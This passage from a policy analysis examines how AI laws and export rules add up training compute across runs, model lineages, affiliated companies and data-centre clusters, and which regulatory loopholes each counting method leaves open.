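The result is much clearer than any from the EU ETS, perhaps because the targets applied directly to each firm, whereas a European plant could buy allowances cheaply or receive them free. It shows that a rule can lose much of its effect if it stops at the company boundary and the owner has other companies in the same business. The affiliate already exists and does real work, so the owner does not need to set up a shell company or sell anything.

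Chen and colleagues also used an economic model to estimate that policies based on public information about which firms belonged together could have increased total energy savings by 10%. China did not try such a policy, so the estimate depends on the model. It also assumes that ownership records are good enough to identify affiliates. A group that expected regulators to use those records would have a reason to make its ownership harder to trace or to move work to independent contractors.

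## Adding up compute across training runs

Unlike the capacity of a boiler, training compute accumulates over time, perhaps over several years and on chips the developer no longer owns. A regulator cannot tell from the equipment which compute to add together, because one cluster may train ten unrelated models in a year and one model may be trained on three clusters. A rule on training compute therefore needs a way to decide which runs belong to the same model, rather than the boundary of an installation.

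A plant's capacity falls when its owner scraps a boiler, but a model's total training compute can only rise, because a developer cannot remove computation already used to train it. Neither the AI Act nor the laws of California and New York set a period after which old training stops counting. Such a period would give developers an incentive to wait until earlier training no longer counted.

### What the European Union counts

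The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute. The EU kept this wording when it amended the Act in July 2026, according to the European Commission's consolidated text. A recital gives three examples of what to include: pre-training, the long run that gives a model its general abilities; fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it; and generating synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model.

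Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to it, before or after release. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They cover the simplest way of splitting training to stay under a threshold, in which a developer saves the parameters after one run and continues from them in a second, because both runs count towards one model.

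The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply it as follows:

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| All training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Training of earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
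| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores the new model's answers | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through what the staff learn | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. The count excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. Taken literally, this exclusion lets a developer lower its count by publishing its own synthetic data. Few would do so for that reason alone, since competitors could then use the data too.

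A provider must estimate the total before pre-training starts. If it expects to exceed the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The provider can calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and their hours of use, or estimate the number of operations from the model's design. For many language models, the total is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6×10^24 FLOP.

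The estimate has to be accurate only to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, so a model reported at 8×10^24 FLOP could have taken 1.04×10^25. The rating on a boiler's plate is much more precise. Close to the threshold, this tolerance may matter more than whether a developer includes a small fine-tuning run.

### When another company modifies the model

The Commission applies a different test when a company modifies someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

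The one-third test determines who has obligations, and it can leave a total that nobody has to report. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2.5×10^24, for a total of 1.05×10^25. The second company is not a provider because its modification used only 31% as much compute as the original training, and the first does not have to count another company's compute. If the second company used 3×10^24 instead, it would become the provider and would apparently have to count the original training too, for a total of 1.1×10^25.

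The guidelines also do not specify whether one company's successive modifications add up. If each round could use 30% of the compute already in the model, three rounds would multiply the total by about 2.2, though no single round would pass the one-third threshold. The safer reading is to add up all rounds by the same company and compare the sum with the original model's compute.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article by lawyers in Technology's Legal Edge, argues that the threshold of a third of the original compute is too high. The lawyers have seen institutions quickly change the capabilities of openly available models by fine-tuning them with modest data and far less compute than that. Adding up runs more carefully would not help in such cases, because the total would still be small. The Commission acknowledges that few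 modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The clause applies as clearly as the European rule does to a developer that divides training into successive runs.

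California's law is much less detailed, however. It does not mention synthetic data, merged models or failed experiments, and it does not explain how large a modification must be to count as "material". Unlike the AI Act, it counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so the same training could give a developer a higher total in California.

SB 53 applies to a developer that has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. A company that plans three stages that together exceed this threshold is covered from the first stage, if the state can show what it planned. If the company planned only one stage and added the others later, the law covers it once the total passes the threshold.

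New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same wording as California's law for counting compute.

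Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the original New York law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this provision, along with the $100 million cost threshold for other frontier models.

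Nobody has an exact count of the models above each threshold, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known above 10^26. Both figures are almost certainly far too low now, given the increase Bertuzzi expected during 2026.

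The thresholds may change. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the EU threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year, and California's first official recommendations on its definitions are due by 1 January 2027. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but officials would still need to know which runs to add together.

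### Ways to need less training compute

A developer may also stay below a threshold by getting more capability out of each operation. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to do this and proposed a correction for each. They wrote before SB 53 existed, when Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos opposed counting all of it, because most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute and regulators could not follow every case. The model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model's general performance. Using published data on how performance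 improves with compute, they calculated that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, about twice the random variation. They therefore proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or several.

This cut-off would let some models avoid the threshold. A developer could train a model with 9.5×10^25 operations and fine-tune it with 1.3×10^25, or 13.7% of the original amount. The total would be 1.08×10^26, but the fine-tuning would not count. SB 53 and the European guidelines avoid this by counting all of the developer's own fine-tuning. They instead protect small companies by limiting when someone who modifies another company's model has obligations.

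Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and two similar techniques in reinforcement learning, which reuse an existing model, can reduce the compute needed to train a new one by up to about ten times. They proposed either covering every model whose "teacher" exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models trained this way, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

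A tenfold saving is at the high end of their evidence. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled language models needed 60% less compute, which is a 2.5-fold saving. They also partly infer the saving from model size, but a model with a tenth of the parameters takes a tenth of the compute only if its developer trains it on the same amount of data. A tenfold reduction would therefore cover many models that had saved much less.

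In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds new parameters and continues training the larger one. Estimates of the compute saved range from 20% to 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a European threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or 2×10^24 FLOP to be cautious.

Adding the runs together hardly closes the gap created by expanding a small model into a larger one. In one experiment, the small model took only 1% of the total compute, yet the expanded model needed about half as much as one trained from scratch. A developer might spend 5×10^22 FLOP on the small model and 5×10^24 on expanding it, and match a model that took 10^25. The total of 5.05×10^24 is correct, and the developer has hidden nothing. Expansion reduces the compute needed, as other improvements in training methods do, and is probably better handled by revising the threshold for everyone.

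Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. A model can often give better answers if it does more computation for each one, for example by producing many attempts and choosing the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute, and even more in mathematics and coding. They proposed converting the extra inference into training compute, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^26 FLOP if it used 1,000 times the usual inference.

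The amount of inference compute depends on who runs the model and can differ between requests, so the same parameters might be below the threshold on one customer's computer and above it on another's. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that heavy inference makes every answer more expensive, which limits its appeal as a way around the law.

The later texts have closed some of these gaps:

| Technique | European guidelines | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
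|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Closed for the provider's own work | Closed for the developer's own work |
| Distillation | Open, though generating private data counts | Open |
| Expansion | Both stages count, but with no correction for the saving | Both stages probably count, but with no correction for the saving |
| Inference | Open, except when it produces training data | Open |

Legislators have mostly chosen to count more of the actual computation rather than adopt the conversion factors. This is easier to defend because a developer can look up how many operations it performed, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their factors come from experiments not designed to measure them.

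### A total for the model lineage

The texts so far can be turned into a more general rule by adding up a model lineage, which consists of all the runs and earlier models whose results feed into a given model. For a model *M*, the total is

*C*(*M*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the operations used in the *n* different runs in its lineage. The list starts with every run that adjusted *M*'s own parameters. If *M* began with the parameters of earlier models, the runs in their lineages go on the list as well. Each run appears only once. To match the European guidelines, a run's figure should include the computation used to generate private synthetic data for it.

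Suppose a developer trains a model in three successive runs:

| Run | Compute of the run | Total for the lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| Further training a year later | 3×10^24 | 9×10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 |

No single run comes close to the European threshold, but the finished model's total compute exceeds it. Under the guidelines, the developer must notify the Commission once it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold, so it should not wait for the third run to end. An equivalent example under SB 53 would need each figure to be ten times as large.

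Suppose a developer trains three models from scratch with 4×10^24 FLOP each and merges them by averaging their parameters. The averaging takes almost no computation, but the merged model's lineage contains all three runs, so its total training compute is 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The European guidelines expressly require this addition. SB 53 is less clear because it refers to "the original training run" in the singular, but this model has three.

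The total compute may overstate what the merged model can do. Averaging separately trained models often works badly, and a single run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP would probably produce a much better model than merging does. In the EU, the provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding the threshold. It must supply the evidence, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. SB 53 has no similar procedure, so adding the runs together requires a stronger justification there.

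### Leaving out small runs

Because a developer may carry out thousands of small runs, a legislator might want to exclude them, as the EU ETS excludes units under 3 MW. Suppose a rule ignored every run below 10^23 FLOP, which is 1% of the European threshold. A developer could then divide a training job of 1.2×10^25 FLOP into 121 runs of about 9.9×10^22 FLOP each, all continuing from the same parameters, and none of that compute would be counted.

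This is the same gap that lets an owner install ten 2.9 MW boilers, but an AI developer can exploit it far more easily. Training programs usually save the parameters at regular intervals in case the hardware fails, so the developer only has to stop the job and start it again. Making the exclusion smaller does not help much, because restarting a job 10,000 times is almost as easy as restarting it 100 times.

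Applying the exclusion to the whole lineage avoids the problem. For example, the rule could ignore runs below 10^23 only if they totaled no more than 5×10^23 across the lineage, and otherwise count them all. The 121 runs would then count in full. A developer could leave out at most 5×10^23, so any model above 1.05×10^25 would still exceed the threshold, however many runs its training was split into.

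Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% cut-off for fine-tuning similarly applies to all rounds combined. Under California's vetoed 2024 bill, *SB 1047*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations. Read literally, this threshold applied to each round separately, so two rounds of 2×10^25 operations would each have fallen below it, although their total exceeded it.

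### Counting the same run twice

A training run can enter a model's lineage by more than one route. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3.6×10^24 FLOP, makes three copies and fine-tunes each for a different task with 4×10^23 FLOP. Each copy then has a total of 4×10^24, including the base run. If the developer merges the copies, adding their totals gives 1.2×10^25, as for the three models trained from scratch, but this counts the base run three times. Counting each run once gives 4.8×10^24, less than half the threshold.

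Merging generally works best for models that share a base, so a rule that told developers to add up the merged models' totals would often count the base's training compute more than once. The formula avoids this by adding up runs instead. A developer therefore needs to give each run a permanent identifier and record which earlier parameters it started from.

One run can rightly count toward the totals of several models. If a developer trains a base model with 8×10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes three copies with 10^24 FLOP each, each copy has a lineage total of 9×10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The three fine-tuning runs are not added together because none of them contributes to another copy's parameters.

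The guidelines are ambiguous here. They treat everything the provider does after pre-training as part of the same model's life, so all three copies could count as one model with 1.1×10^25 FLOP. But their general rule is that computation counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities, which supports three separate totals. Separate totals make more sense if the developer sells the copies as different products than if it sells them as a single chatbot that sends each question to the most suitable copy, because the chatbot's users benefit from all 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

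### Learning from another firm's model

Distillation is harder to fit into a lineage because the new model is trained on the old model's outputs and doesn't start from its parameters. Suppose a firm pays to use a rival's model, which has 500 billion parameters and took 5×10^25 FLOP to train. The firm uses it to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains its own model on that text with 6×10^24 FLOP. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing the data took about 10^24 FLOP.

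| What counts | Total for the new model |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 6×10^24 |
| Its own training and the generation of private data, as in the EU | 7×10^24 |
| The teacher's training as well | 5.7×10^25 |

The European rule excludes the teacher's training for good practical reasons. The firm probably does not know how much compute its rival used, and may not even know the number of parameters, which it needs to estimate the 10^24 FLOP. Counting the teacher's training in full would also give absurd results for small models. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP on a few of the rival's answers would total more than 5×10^25 FLOP, although it might be able to do very little.

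But the exclusion also applies when the developer trained the teacher itself. Pistillo and Villalobos warned that a developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled version that stays below. In California, the distilled model would not count as a frontier model, but training the large one is enough to make the company a frontier developer. If the company also meets the revenue test, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the large model internally.

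In the EU, the result depends on whether the unreleased teacher model counts as on the market. Under the guidelines, a model does if it is used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. The Commission could argue that producing the training data for a commercial model is such a process, but the guidelines do not give this example.

New York's original provision was a reasonable compromise. It applied only if the teacher was a frontier model, the model trained on its outputs had similar capabilities, and that new model's compute cost more than $5 million. This would have excluded a small model trained on a few of the teacher's answers. But it would also have required someone to judge whether two models had similar capabilities, which is much harder than adding up operations.

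### Abandoned experiments

Developers often try several approaches and discard most of the results. The European guidelines do not count an experiment's compute if the experiment improves the final model only through what people learned from it. The lineage formula also excludes this compute, because the discarded parameters never enter the final model.

This limit is firmer than an exclusion for "research" would be, because what the developer calls a run makes no difference if the parameters end up in the product. Suppose a developer shelves a run after 4×10^24 FLOP because the results are disappointing, and a new team continues from the saved parameters two years later. The compute from the first run then starts counting again, so the developer has to keep records of abandoned runs for as long as it keeps their parameters.

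Selection among finished models is a less clear case. A developer might train five models with 3×10^24 FLOP each, test them and release the best. Only the released model's run is in its lineage, so the total is 3×10^24 FLOP. Leaving out the other four is the better rule, because the released model is no more capable than if the developer had been lucky and trained it first, and counting all five runs would put an ordinary model above the threshold. The argument for including them is that the guidelines count discarded samples of synthetic data because the developer needed them to find the good ones, and the same could be said of the four discarded models.

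## Adding up compute across companies

A model's lineage total is the same however many companies contributed to it, but someone has to add up the runs, report the result and take responsibility for the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 6×10^25 operations, and another continues training from the saved parameters with 6×10^25 more. The total of 1.2×10^26 exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, but each company can truthfully say that it used less than that.

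### Control of the company and control of the training

An affiliate test adds up two companies' compute if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. An operator test, like the one in the EU ETS, instead depends on who controls the activity. For AI, that would be whoever decides how the training proceeds, even if someone else owns the chips and employs the engineers.

An official can often apply an affiliate test using company registers, without knowing anything about the training. An operator test takes more work, because the official has to find out who chose the data, who could stop the run and who kept the parameters. Much of this evidence is in private contracts.

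| Arrangement | Does an affiliate test link the companies? | Who controls the training? |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary continues its parent's model | Yes | Usually the parent |
| A joint venture continues a model from one of its two equal owners | Often not | The owner, then the venture |
| A contractor trains a model to a developer's instructions | No | The developer |
| A start-up continues a model that an unrelated firm released | No | Each company controls its own run |
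| A company trains one model through several cloud accounts | Yes, if the accounts belong to it or its affiliates | The company |

An affiliate test is most useful for subsidiaries, because a parent can give a subsidiary its own managers and budget and still own everything it produces. In China's energy-saving programme, unregulated affiliates replaced 40% of the output that regulated firms cut. Ownership can determine who counts the training runs, but they should count only the runs in a model's lineage, so two affiliates that train unrelated models should not have to add their compute together.

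Two companies that each own half of a joint venture might both lack control of it. A legislator could lower the threshold for control, for example to a quarter of the shares, but this would also link developers to large investors who have no say in the training.

The start-up is the hardest case. Holding it responsible for the original training compute seems unfair because it had no influence over that training, but its model may be as capable as one that a single company trained from start to finish. Only a rule that counts compute across a model's whole lineage would cover the start-up, which would then need to know how much compute the original developer had used.

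Using several cloud accounts does not change a company's total compute, but it can hide that total from the cloud provider, especially if the accounts are in the names of subsidiaries or employees. US export rules already require companies that import certain chips into China or Macau to vet their customers, including those who use the chips remotely, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A cloud provider that makes such checks could also find out which accounts have the same owner.

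### California adds up revenue but not compute

Under the affiliate test in SB 53, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that earned $20 million is therefore large if its parent earned $3 billion.

Revenue does not include money from investors. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but earned only $100 million falls below the limit, unless its affiliates have enough revenue. A cloud company with a minority stake usually isn't an affiliate, even if all the training runs on its chips.

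The law's definition of a frontier developer has no similar clause for compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law applies to entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. The developer itself must also have used, or intended to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. On a literal reading, neither company in the example of two 6×10^25 runs meets this condition, even if one owns the other. The state could argue that the parent started the whole job and intended to use its subsidiary's chips, but it would need evidence of the plan. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute condition would make it clear that affiliates' compute counts toward the threshold.

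Federal legislators have also used revenue to identify large developers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which defined a large developer as one with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, as ArcaMax reported. A revenue threshold needs to include affiliates' revenue, because otherwise a laboratory that earned little and was funded by its parent company would not count as large.

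### Who is the provider in the EU

The AI Act places its obligations on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. This definition works well when training is contracted out, because a company that pays another to train a model and then sells it is the provider. If a consortium develops a model, the Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider.

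Under the guidelines, a model's total also includes later work that others do on the provider's behalf. A subsidiary that fine-tunes its parent's model for the parent therefore adds to the parent's total.

The result is less certain if the subsidiary sells the modified model under its own name. It might then count as a separate company modifying someone else's model. The one-third test would apply, and if the modification fell below that threshold, neither company might have to report the combined compute. To prevent this, the Commission would have to show that the subsidiary was really working for its parent.

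### The American chip rule of November 2026

US export controls rely more heavily on common ownership. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies even if the recipient is elsewhere, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the requirement by buying the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary.

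But the subsidiary could still rent them. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had held that the controls did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS narrowed this exemption on 19 November 2026 with the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to or for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in one of those countries. A data centre that starts doing so after the chips arrive also needs a licence. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

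The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. If each chip performed 4×10^14 useful operations a second, 760 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

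TPP, like a boiler's thermal input, is a rate, so a customer just below the threshold can still train a large model by renting the chips for long enough.

The rule adds up computing power within one data centre and across "linked" data centres, which are networked to share work and data as one. It is less clear whether it also adds up the computing power of affiliates. Suppose two subsidiaries of a Chinese group each rent 7 million TPP in the same data centre. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each subsidiary has a separate total and stays below the threshold. But the rule also covers indirect access. If both subsidiaries are working on a model for their parent, the parent arguably has access to 14 million TPP. In another passage BIS refers to "companies", which could even mean that unrelated Chinese customers count together.

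Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Until BIS clarifies the method, the safest course for a data centre operator is to add up the compute used by all accounts in the same group, since it must investigate who owns and controls its customers anyway.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

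A law that applied to companies rather than models would not need to add up training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their sample wording, the law would apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

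A company that spends $3 billion would then have the same duties whether it trained one model with 2×10^26 operations or twenty with 10^25 each, so splitting a training run would not reduce them. It might, for example, have to regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it found in any of its models. Officials would not have to decide whether a fine-tuned copy was a new model.

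Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute is a good guide to risk. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It could outperform many frontier models in coding, but its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. Training compute will also become harder to define if models keep learning while customers use them, since the training would never end. Some risks, such as the theft of a secret training method or the combined abilities of many small models working together, do not depend on any one model's compute.

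Under their proposal, however, a developer would have a reason to split the company instead of the run. A group that spent $1.5 billion could divide the spending equally between two subsidiaries, leaving each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company's obligations (piercing the corporate veil) or pool the assets and debts of related companies in a bankruptcy. Labour law can treat several companies as one employer, and banking regulators test whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI.

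These tools work well for shell companies and subsidiaries. A test of common control would probably be the most useful, because a company can apply it before it starts training, whereas courts usually pierce the corporate veil only after something has gone wrong. But none of the tools helps much if the companies have different owners and really are independent.

New entrants are another difficulty. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up could therefore exceed California's threshold while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan see sparing smaller companies as an advantage of their approach. They accept that it may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how to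 regulate those models.

A spin-off could have the same effect. If a developer moved a biology team with a $300 million budget into a separate company, a test of common control would link the two companies only while the same owners controlled both. Once new investors took control of the new company, the team could continue its work outside the rules.

A spending threshold can also cover a company whose models are harmless. A firm that spent $1.2 billion on many modest chatbots might have to comply even if none of them was close to the frontier. The sample wording limits this problem by counting only work on models with broad abilities, which excludes a bank's fraud detector.

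Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could combine spending with training compute. Covering only companies that exceed both thresholds would exempt the firm with the modest chatbots, but a large developer could again escape by splitting its runs. If the law covered companies that exceed either threshold, a developer would have to stay below both to escape, but more companies would be covered. SB 53 takes the narrower approach for its strictest duties, which apply only to frontier developers with high revenue. A group can therefore avoid those duties, however much it earns, by dividing a run between affiliates to stay below the compute threshold.

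### Selling a half-trained model

A developer could also copy the sale in *Granarolo*. Suppose it trains a model with 7×10^25 operations, then sells the half-trained model and the team responsible for it to an independent company. The buyer completes the training with another 6×10^25 operations. The seller pays a fixed price for ten years of exclusive access to the finished model. The buyer needs the seller's approval to change the model's design, and the seller can buy the model back.

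The buyer decides how to complete the training. The CJEU held in *Granarolo* that approval and buy-back rights did not directly give the dairy control over the running of the unit it had sold, and the same reasoning would probably apply here. The available tests give the following results:

| Test | Does it cover the finished model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | No | Neither company controls the other |
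| Operator of each run | No | Each company controls only its own run, and both runs are below the threshold |
| SB 53 | Probably not | Neither company used more than 10^26 operations |
| EU rules, with a tenth of the compute | Probably | The company that puts the model on the market must count the training it builds on |
| Spending above $1 billion | Only if its developer spends enough | The buyer's run costs about $80 million |
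| Lineage total, counted by whoever completes the model | Yes | The total is 1.3×10^26 |

Whether SB 53 covers the seller depends on what the seller originally planned. If it planned to do all the training itself, it intended to use 1.3×10^26 operations and was a frontier developer from the start. If it planned the sale before training began, it intended to use only 7×10^25 operations. The law would therefore be more likely to cover a developer that changed its plans than one that had always intended to split the training.

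The European result could change if the seller released the half-trained model before the sale, because the one-third test for modifications would then apply. The buyer in this example would still be the provider, because its run is 86% as large as the seller's. A buyer whose run was less than a third as large as the seller's might not have to report the total.

Under the spending threshold, the seller might still have to comply because of its other work, but the buyer would be developing the model. An authority could count the seller's access fees as R&D spending if those fees funded the training. That would not bring the buyer under the law, although only the buyer could test the model during training or change how it was trained.

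In *Granarolo*, the dairy's heat plant could run without the cogeneration unit, which helped the Court to treat them as separate installations. The sale also differs because the buyer's run starts from the seller's parameters and so cannot be separated from the seller's run. The lineage total therefore stays the same whatever the terms of the contract. The buyer is the best choice to report it because it controls the finished model. It cannot measure computation done before the sale, though, so the seller would have to hand over its training records along with the parameters.

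## Adding up compute across clusters and data centres

A single company can divide a training run among clusters in several places. This does not change the model's total compute, which the AI Act and SB 53 count wherever the chips are. But a law can also set a threshold for clusters, so that officials learn about large ones before anyone trains a model on them. This kind of threshold, like the 20 MW threshold, needs a boundary that defines which equipment to add together.

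### Operations per second as the counterpart of megawatts

A cluster's maximum speed, in operations per second, is the closest AI equivalent of a boiler's rated thermal input. Both are rates that an inspector can work out from the equipment. The training compute that a cluster can supply is

*C* = *R* × *u* × *t*

where *R* is its theoretical maximum speed, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* is the running time in seconds.

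Executive Order 14110, in force until January 2025, contained a threshold of this kind. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and computing power to the US government. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the text of the order on GovInfo set three conditions for a cluster:

- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
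- A data centre network of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them, directly or through other machines.
- It had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 9.9×10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold equals about 101,000 H100s. The same chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify which to use. The owner of 60,000 H100s could therefore have used the 16-bit speed to argue that they were below the threshold, while an official could have used the 8-bit speed to argue that they were above it. The American chip rule largely avoids this problem by using total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

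As with the chip rule's threshold, an owner just below the limit could still train a large model by running the chips for longer. The cluster reports would also have given officials a second source of information on training runs above the order's other threshold of 10^26 operations for a model.

### Four clusters and one model

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days at 40% of maximum speed, either on one cluster at the threshold or on four clusters in different towns, each a quarter of that size.

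| | One large cluster | Each of four smaller clusters | The four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed (operations per second) | 10^20 | 2.5×10^19 | 10^20 |
| Operations in 90 days | 3.1×10^26 | 7.8×10^25 | 3.1×10^26 |
| Covered by the order's cluster definition? | Yes | No | No |

An inspector who visited one of the smaller clusters would find less than 10^26 operations, although the model took three times that amount.

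Linking the four sites with very fast fibre would not have changed the result, because the order counted machines together only if they were in one data centre as well as on a fast network. The order also did not add together separate clusters with the same owner. In the EU ETS, by contrast, the CJEU treated EPZ's coal store as part of the power station even though they were 800 metres apart.

The co-location condition also affected a planned rule on models. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own test, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the three conditions. A model trained across two data centres, neither of which met the conditions alone, would not have counted,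 however much compute its training took.

The order did not define "a single datacenter" either. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in Ohio with hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, some of them quickly built temporary-style structures. Miles of fibre connect the buildings so that the chips work as "a single machine", and Meta used the first phase to train its Muse Wonder models. Prometheus is one cluster if "datacenter" means a campus, but several if it means a building, in which case each building would need to reach 10^20 by itself.

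### The limit of 16 chips in a proposed treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a lower cluster threshold. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. To enforce this, countries would have to keep every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is any amount of equipment as fast as one H100, so the threshold is about 1.6×10^16 operations per second, roughly 1/6,300 of the order's threshold. The rule would also cover any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s.

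The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on the same tasks. The four clusters in the example would count as one under the last condition, even if the connections between them were slow.

A test based on co-location alone is too broad for some purposes. It counts three servers with eight H100s each as a cluster if they are in the same building, even if three unrelated companies own them and no cable connects them. A test this broad may be acceptable in a treaty that aims to monitor nearly all AI chips, but it would be hard to justify in a law that imposed expensive duties on each owner.

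Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly by working backwards from the totals. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. The same method can be used for other thresholds by rearranging the formula:

*R* = *C* / (*u* × *t*)

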